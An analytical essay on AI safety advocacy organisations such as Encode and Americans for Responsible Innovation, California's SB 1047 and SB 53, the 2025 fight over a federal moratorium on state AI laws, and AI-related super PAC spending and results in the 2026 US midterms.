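Encode added catastrophic risk to an agenda of near-term harms. Sneha Revanur founded it as Encode Justice in 2020, at age 15, and it focused mainly on biased algorithms in areas such as criminal justice. By April 2023 it had taught workshops to more than 15,000 students, according to InfluenceWatch's *Encode Justice*, and its funders included the Omidyar Network and the Princeton Prize in Race Relations.

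Revanur said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, that friends had tried without much success to persuade her to take catastrophic risk seriously. Using ChatGPT in her first year of college changed her mind. She used to worry that society would rely on AI that wasn't good enough, and now she worries more that society is unprepared for how capable AI will become.

In 2024 Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced. California lets outside organizations co-sponsor a bill and help negotiate its details. The other co-sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to adopt safety and security protocols before training them, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer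 Protection Committee (2025) explains. Revanur testified on it twice, according to CalMatters' *Sneha Revanur*. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Newsom then set up a commission of experts, which recommended transparency rules and whistleblower protections. These became the core of SB 53, which Encode also co-sponsored. The law took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest AI developers to publish safety protocols, but it leaves out SB 1047's shutdown switches and some restrictions on releasing models. Encode and its allies also had to give up independent audits.

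Revanur accepts that SB 53 was easier to pass because new AI models had made legislators more anxious. She argues that the campaign for SB 1047 also helped, by familiarizing them with the idea and prompting the governor to create his commission. She says Encode's negotiating is the reason SB 53 covers models that companies use internally before releasing them. Successive drafts of the bill and records of the negotiations could help to test this last claim. Until someone checks them, it is reasonable to think that Encode influenced the law, but unclear by how much.

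The other concern was that a weak law would become the model for other states. Revanur replies that Illinois passed a stronger bill with independent audits, and that states find it easier to act once another has gone first. This is a good reply so far, although Congress could still copy the weaker law.

Encode's broad agenda might have helped it find supporters. It recruited labor unions and Hollywood actors to support SB 1047, and actors already had a reason to care about AI because it can copy their voices and faces. But Encode had two co-sponsors with their own contacts, so the actors and unions might have supported the bill anyway.

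The laws stayed narrow. In *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, Wiener says he never meant SB 53 to address every risk from AI and left discrimination, job loss and deepfakes to other bills. Encode therefore resembles Friends of the Earth, a multi-issue organization whose Big Ask campaign sought a law on one subject.

Encode also changed its methods, so it's harder to tell what effect the new agenda had. It used to rely on unpaid high school and college students, who could flood a member of Congress with calls. Revanur says it was hard to turn their work into political results, so Encode became a more professional organization that lobbies and builds coalitions. This is awkward for people who want AI safety to build a mass following, because Encode already had an enthusiastic one and decided it wasn't worth the effort.

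Revanur describes her approach to politics as "if you do everything, you will win". Like Willard's slogan in its original sense, this means trying many tactics. Encode still has to limit its issues, and Revanur says it keeps clear internal rules about what it will and won't support. When a partner asks Encode to back a child-safety bill, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, checks whether the bill would restrict free speech. This check is sensible, but it takes time from a lawyer who also works on catastrophic risk.

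Encode may have partly replaced its old agenda rather than adding to it. It has dropped "Justice" from its name, and in the interview Revanur mentions criminal justice only as the group's starting point. It has continued to work on other near-term harms, and Revanur has celebrated progress on a bipartisan bill against sharing intimate images without consent. The change was probably a gain for people worried about catastrophic risk, because Encode helped to pass a law on the subject, but it may have been a loss for people worried about biased algorithms in courts. Comparing Encode's funders, staff and campaigns in 2022 and 2026 would show how much of the original work remains.

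Encode's experience also suggests that people who care about one kind of harm don't automatically care about the other. It looks for political candidates who will champion action on catastrophic risk and also have ambitious plans on jobs and children's safety, but Revanur says this combination has been hard to find.

### Americans for Responsible Innovation

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) seems to have been broad from the start. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded it in late 2023 and launched it publicly in March 2024. In their launch statement, *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (2024), they promised to advocate for policies that protect the public while supporting innovation. They did not limit the group to extreme risks or even to AI, which they described as one of several emerging technologies.

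Axios' *New approach to regulating AI* (2024) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wanted, at its launch, a comprehensive set of AI rules adapted from finance, cybersecurity and nuclear energy. This is evidence that ARI began with a wide agenda, but not proof, because an organization could use rules from all three industries to prevent one kind of disaster. ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* is more explicit, listing current harms, national security and emerging risks, but it describes the organization in 2026. ARI's first policy papers and lobbying reports would show whether its agenda was wide from the start.

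Lobbying reports don't always show how many issues a group works on. In a July 2026 filing with the U.S. Senate, ARI listed work under the code for the computer industry, which covers both chatbots and superintelligence. A researcher who relied on such codes could mistake ARI for a single-issue organization.

Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* (2026) reported that ARI announced a program in September 2026 to advocate for AI policy in all 50 states. According to Rocco's announcement for ARI, a dozen new staff will support work on risks from the most powerful models and on threats to workers, children and families. ARI has therefore expanded to new places but kept much the same range of issues, as ControlAI did with a much narrower agenda.

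Unlike groups that widened their agendas later, ARI started broad, so nobody can accuse it of abandoning its original cause. Its growth also shows that a group with a broad agenda can raise money and hire people. But ARI never had a narrower agenda to compare with, so it is unknown whether one would have achieved more. One clue would be how its staff divide their time when bills on children and bills on powerful models reach a legislature in the same week.

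### Using child safety as a vehicle

When a catastrophic risk group campaigns on child safety, people may suspect it of using grieving parents to advance another cause. Some advocates come close to saying they do this. John Sherman, who runs the nonprofit GuardRail Now, told Transformer that his main concern is existential risk but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He wants the movement to run "full speed ahead" toward people worried about their children or about data centers.

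Child-safety groups have reason to be wary of partners with other motives. In spring 2026, some of them left the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition after learning that OpenAI was funding it. OpenAI's interests differ from those of an AI safety nonprofit, but parents might react similarly to any partner that hid its reasons for helping them.

Revanur answers that Encode brings in groups that already care about an issue and lets them speak for themselves. Mothers whose children have died after using AI companions tell their own stories, and Encode doesn't claim to represent them. FLI's campaign likewise features Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide and has her own reasons to want regulation. FLI also says publicly that its mission is to prevent extreme risks, so a partner can easily find out what else it wants.

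Openness makes it harder to accuse these groups of deception, but it doesn't show how they would treat child safety if it competed with their other goals. In a negotiation, legislators might offer to keep safety tests for powerful models in exchange for dropping protections for children, or the reverse. Parents could learn a lot about a group's priorities from which offer it accepted, and from whether it kept working on a chatbot bill after legislators removed everything relevant to catastrophic risk.

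## The 2025 fight over state AI laws and the 2026 US midterms

Senators have already tried to protect some state AI laws by giving up others. In spring 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into President Trump's budget bill. This was an attempt at preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In late June, Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws that protect children online or stop companies from copying artists' voices. The deal did not exempt laws on catastrophic risk. Blackburn abandoned it about a day later, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

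### Many reasons to oppose one ban

The moratorium's opponents had little in common. *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* describes a petition by Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology. Mothers Against Media Addiction, the Center for Humane Technology and Encode supported the petition. Musicians wanted to keep state laws against AI copies of their voices, and Republican governors objected to Congress taking power from the states. Groups worried about catastrophic risk wanted to protect bills such as New York's RAISE Act, which the state legislature had just passed.

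None of these groups had to widen its agenda to join the fight, because the moratorium threatened almost every state AI law. A parents' group could oppose it to protect chatbot laws without taking a position on superintelligence.

The deal between Cruz and Blackburn could have split the opposition. It partly exempted laws protecting children and artists, so the groups that cared about those laws would have had less reason to keep fighting, and the groups that cared about catastrophic risk might have had to continue without them. An organization like Encode, which worked on both kinds of harm, would still have had a reason to object. This is an advantage of a wider agenda, though such an organization might also accept an exemption for one of its issues and give up on the other.

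Blackburn's change of mind is the best clue to whose pressure counted. The 99 to 1 vote overstates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once he had lost Blackburn's support. In December 2025 she proposed her own national rules for AI. Her office's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes an endorsement from the conservative activists Mike Davis and Steve Bannon, who say the plan protects "children, conservatives, communities, and creators". That list doesn't include catastrophic risk. She probably paid more attention to parents, musicians and conservative activists than to AI safety groups, but this is evidence about one senator from a state with a large music industry. No study appears to have traced how the other senators decided.

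Public opinion may have made the decision easier. In a poll that Common Sense Media helped conduct, more than four in five voters, including over three-quarters of Republicans, agreed that AI brings risks and that America "shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The wording was leading, so actual opposition was probably lower.

### Preemption after the vote

By October 2025, the moratorium's backers had signaled that they would try again (Brennan Center, 2025). In December, Trump issued an executive order calling for a single national rulebook. Blackburn offered to turn the order into law, and she now complained that a patchwork of state laws had hindered innovation (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026). Apparently she had objected only to preemption that lacked protections for the people she cared about, so a safety group that took her for a permanent ally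 in 2025 would have misjudged her.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a different trade. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that their 269-page draft would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, in return for a three-year freeze on state laws. Safety groups had long wanted such audits, but one group thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and labor unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats also opposed it.

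GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the freeze as covering state laws on AI development. If that means how companies build models, many state laws on chatbots and deepfakes might have stayed in force, and the consumer advocates were partly defending laws that other groups cared about. They may also have feared that courts would read the freeze more broadly.

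In September, groups from several fields sent Senate leaders a joint letter, which ARI (2026) published. The signers included safety groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, along with Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies. They asked for binding federal standards for advanced AI, independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. They warned of "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" and mentioned chatbot rules for children only among other measures that deserved attention.

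The letter shows that organizations known for other issues will sometimes sign demands about catastrophic risk. Some of the safety groups that signed also work on children's safety, which may have helped them find partners, but the summer's incidents with AI agents had alarmed many people anyway. Signing a letter also takes little effort. A harder test would be whether Consumer Reports would oppose a bill that protected consumers well but overrode state laws on the most powerful models.

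Supporters of preemption have not given up. When Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework for regulating the most powerful models, Londono (2026) replied for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that any federal law would have to override state laws, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. In late November, the privacy group EPIC was still arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Congress had not overridden those laws by then.

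### Rival super PACs

The industry also tried to change who sat in Congress. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the network's one consistent goal was a national framework that overrides state laws. Its largest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

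Public First formed to oppose it and backed supporters of AI safety rules in both parties. Brad Carson, one of its leaders, also co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, so he helps run a narrowly focused electoral network as well as a lobbying group with a wide agenda. Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit arm $40 million on the condition that the money not go to elections.

Two newer groups set out to punish candidates friendly to the AI industry. Guardrails Alliance was funded by tech workers and teachers' unions. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that it also advocates for workers' rights and against attempts by AI billionaires to buy elections, which makes it a multi-issue group. Tomorrow Together is a Democratic group that campaigns on AI. Its leaders include Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign.

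| Group | Whom it supported or opposed | Results in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Backed industry allies in both parties | Lost three competitive races, won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Backed supporters of safety rules in both parties | Four Democrats won, four of five Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed candidates with industry support | All five targets lost |
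| Tomorrow Together | Opposed Republicans | All six targets lost |

These results come mainly from *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) and cover the races listed there. Gage counts $27.9 million in spending by the industry's side and $44.4 million by its opponents, the groups that wanted stronger rules. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) gives a slightly higher total of $79 million, of which $50.2 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans.

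Much of the money went to one primary. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress in New York, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The attack on Bores may have frightened other legislators, but it did little to change whether the seat would go to a supporter of regulation.

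After the primaries, Leading the Future mostly avoided close contests. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Backing candidates in safe seats makes a super PAC look more powerful than it is. White (2026) calculated in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A legislator who heard only that Fairshake had won about 92% of its races might fear it more than the evidence justified.

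Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican who lost the Senate race in South Carolina. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation to the group after a backlash from OpenAI's staff, and that the Democratic donor Ron Conway regretted contributing. They think the group repeated Fairshake's mistake of attracting donors from both parties and then alienating some of them with partisan moves. Focusing on a single issue evidently didn't keep Leading the Future from looking partisan.

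It also spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. That spending is hard to reconcile with its own campaign for light regulation.

Public First's results followed party lines. The only Republican it supported who won was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. In Florida's 25th district, Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat supported by Leading the Future, beat Scott Singer, a Republican supported by Public First. If voters had cared mainly about AI safety, Singer should have done well.

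The national swing can't explain Scott Wiener's victory in San Francisco, where a Democrat was certain to win, but he was already a prominent state senator. Public First also spent money on primaries, including $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win the Republican nomination in an Alabama district. That spending may have made a difference in the spring even though he lost in November.

Public First's losses don't show that supporting Republicans was a mistake. A group that had backed only Democrats would have had a better record in 2026 but a worse one in a good year for Republicans. Republican legislators would also have had little reason to listen to it, just as Democrats now have little reason to listen to the NRA. Public First lost some races by supporting candidates from both parties, but it gained access to both. Whether this was worthwhile will depend on how many Republicans vote for safety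 rules.

### Eleven wins against ten people

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together had the most impressive record. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets and all five of Guardrails Alliance's lost, which Gage reports as "11 for 11". But the groups opposed only ten people, because Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both lists. The count also leaves out a Democratic primary in Massachusetts in which Guardrails Alliance spent $35,000 against Dan Koh, who led by 15 to 20 points.

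Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. If the swing alone had given each of the nine a 90% chance of losing, and the races were independent, all nine would have lost about 39% of the time. The same national mood affected all the races, so the chance of all nine losing was even higher. Gage also warns that the effects of the money and the swing are hard to separate.

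The exception is Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles supported by Leading the Future, who lost to Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist. A swing against Republicans can't explain his loss. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that the group planned to spend $1.2 million against Gomez and two Republicans, or about $400,000 each if it divided the money evenly. The race was still too close to call the day after the election, so a modest campaign could have made the difference.

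But Gomez was already vulnerable. In 2022 he had kept his seat with only about 51% of the vote against another challenger from the left. Guardrails Alliance may have chosen him partly for that reason. People who voted for a democratic socialist probably also had views on housing, wages and foreign policy as well as AI. His defeat is the best evidence that the industry's financial support can hurt a Democrat who receives it, but it is only one race. Other Democrats with the same support won comfortably in safe seats where nobody ran a similar campaign against them.

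### What the advertisements were about

A group with a single goal doesn't have to campaign on it. Before the Texas primary in March, Leading the Future's Republican arm ran an ad for the congressional candidate Chris Gober. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that it called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI. The closest reference was to his support for technology investment to "defeat China".

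This can be a sensible way to win a seat, because the network needed Gober's vote in Congress, not his constituents' agreement about AI. But single-issue voters influence politicians partly because they know how those politicians voted on the issue, and they can't learn that from an ad like this one. The network's influence over Gober would come from its money, so when the money runs out or stops winning elections, no group of voters will keep up the pressure.

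Public First's arms also have names that appeal to each party's supporters without mentioning AI. The Democratic arm is called Jobs and Democracy, and the Republican arm is called Defending Our Values.

Guardrails Alliance and other groups took the opposite approach and tried to make the industry's support a liability. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* lists more than 50 organizations that asked politicians to refuse Leading the Future's money, including the climate group Sunrise and the progressive group Indivisible. Like the opponents of the moratorium, these groups could join a campaign with one demand and keep working on their other issues.

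By the autumn, candidates were raising the subject themselves. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran ads against technology companies or data centers, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). The winner in South Carolina, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline". This makes it hard to tell how much the super PACs added to what voters were already hearing.

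### The Alliance for a Better Future

Accounts of the Alliance for a Better Future seem to conflict. It launched in March 2026 as a coalition of conservative groups, including the Heritage Foundation and the Institute for Family Studies, that wanted AI safeguards. *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (Axios, 2026) quotes the alliance's chief executive, Janet Kelly, accusing AI companies of seeking "regulatory and legal amnesty". The Daily Signal (2026) described the alliance as a counterweight to Leading the Future, but in November Gage called it a pro-AI group allied with Leading the Future.

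The November label is based on how the Alliance spent its money. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that it spent about $2 million in total supporting four Republican Senate candidates, in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas. All four lost. The Kansas ad promoted AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit".

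The Alliance more likely supported its party than changed sides on AI. From the start it had described itself as "pro-innovation" as well as "pro-family", so an ad that praised AI wasn't a complete reversal. The Institute for Family Studies signed the September letter in favor of binding standards, so at least one member still wanted them. But no public explanation from the Alliance appears to settle the question, and its spending shouldn't count for either side in a comparison of super PACs.

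If this reading is right, the Alliance shows how a party's other issues can override a group's position on AI. In Michigan, it spent about $1 million to support Mike Rogers against Abdul El-Sayed, who had called for a ban on superintelligent AI. Members had a good reason to prefer El-Sayed if they mainly wanted AI safeguards, but not if they also cared about abortion and taxes.

### Did people vote on AI?

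In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. These were not necessarily single-issue voters, since a person could call AI, food prices and the conflict with Iran all major factors and then vote for the party they always support. The question also combined AI with data centers, so someone angry about electricity bills could give one of those answers without having any opinion about chatbots or superintelligence.

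Other issues probably mattered more to the result. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarizes the journalist Casey Newton's view that voters punished Republicans over high prices, Iran and corruption, and that the administration's support for the AI industry was another important grievance. Pollsters could measure single-issue voting about AI better by asking, as they already do about guns and abortion, whether a voter would support only candidates who share their views.

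The local votes on data centers were much clearer. Voters opposed them in 40 of 41 measures across 10 states, including almost 20 in Ohio. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. Such agreement is rare in American politics, and it must have included many Republicans. However, a Republican could vote to ban a data center and also vote for a senator who welcomed them, so the measures show what voters wanted, but not how much they would give up to get it. Some of these places were also responding to specific projects, so their residents may have felt more strongly than people elsewhere.

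Ohio would be a good place to look for single-issue voters. Sherrod Brown, who defeated Husted, called him "the face of data centers". If some Republican voters abandoned Husted over the issue, he should have run further behind his party's other statewide candidates in places with a data-center measure than in similar places without one. Governor Herrick similarly ran behind the rest of his party's ticket when the Anti-Saloon League defeated him.

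Even if many people did vote on data centers, it is unclear how much this helps groups that work on catastrophic risk, since, as Newton points out, companies can build them elsewhere. The groups that did best in November may also have different goals. Gage's *The AI Factions*, an earlier edition of the same guide, describes a faction that uses concern about deepfakes and job loss to recruit people for demands about wealth and power.

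El-Sayed's victory is more directly relevant, because in October he called superintelligent AI "the existential crisis of our time", and three weeks later he won a Senate seat in a closely divided state. The swing to Democrats may explain his win, but his warnings about catastrophe didn't prevent it. The journalist Shakeel Hashim predicts that in early 2027 Congress will pass a bill on the most powerful models, and that Trump might sign it.
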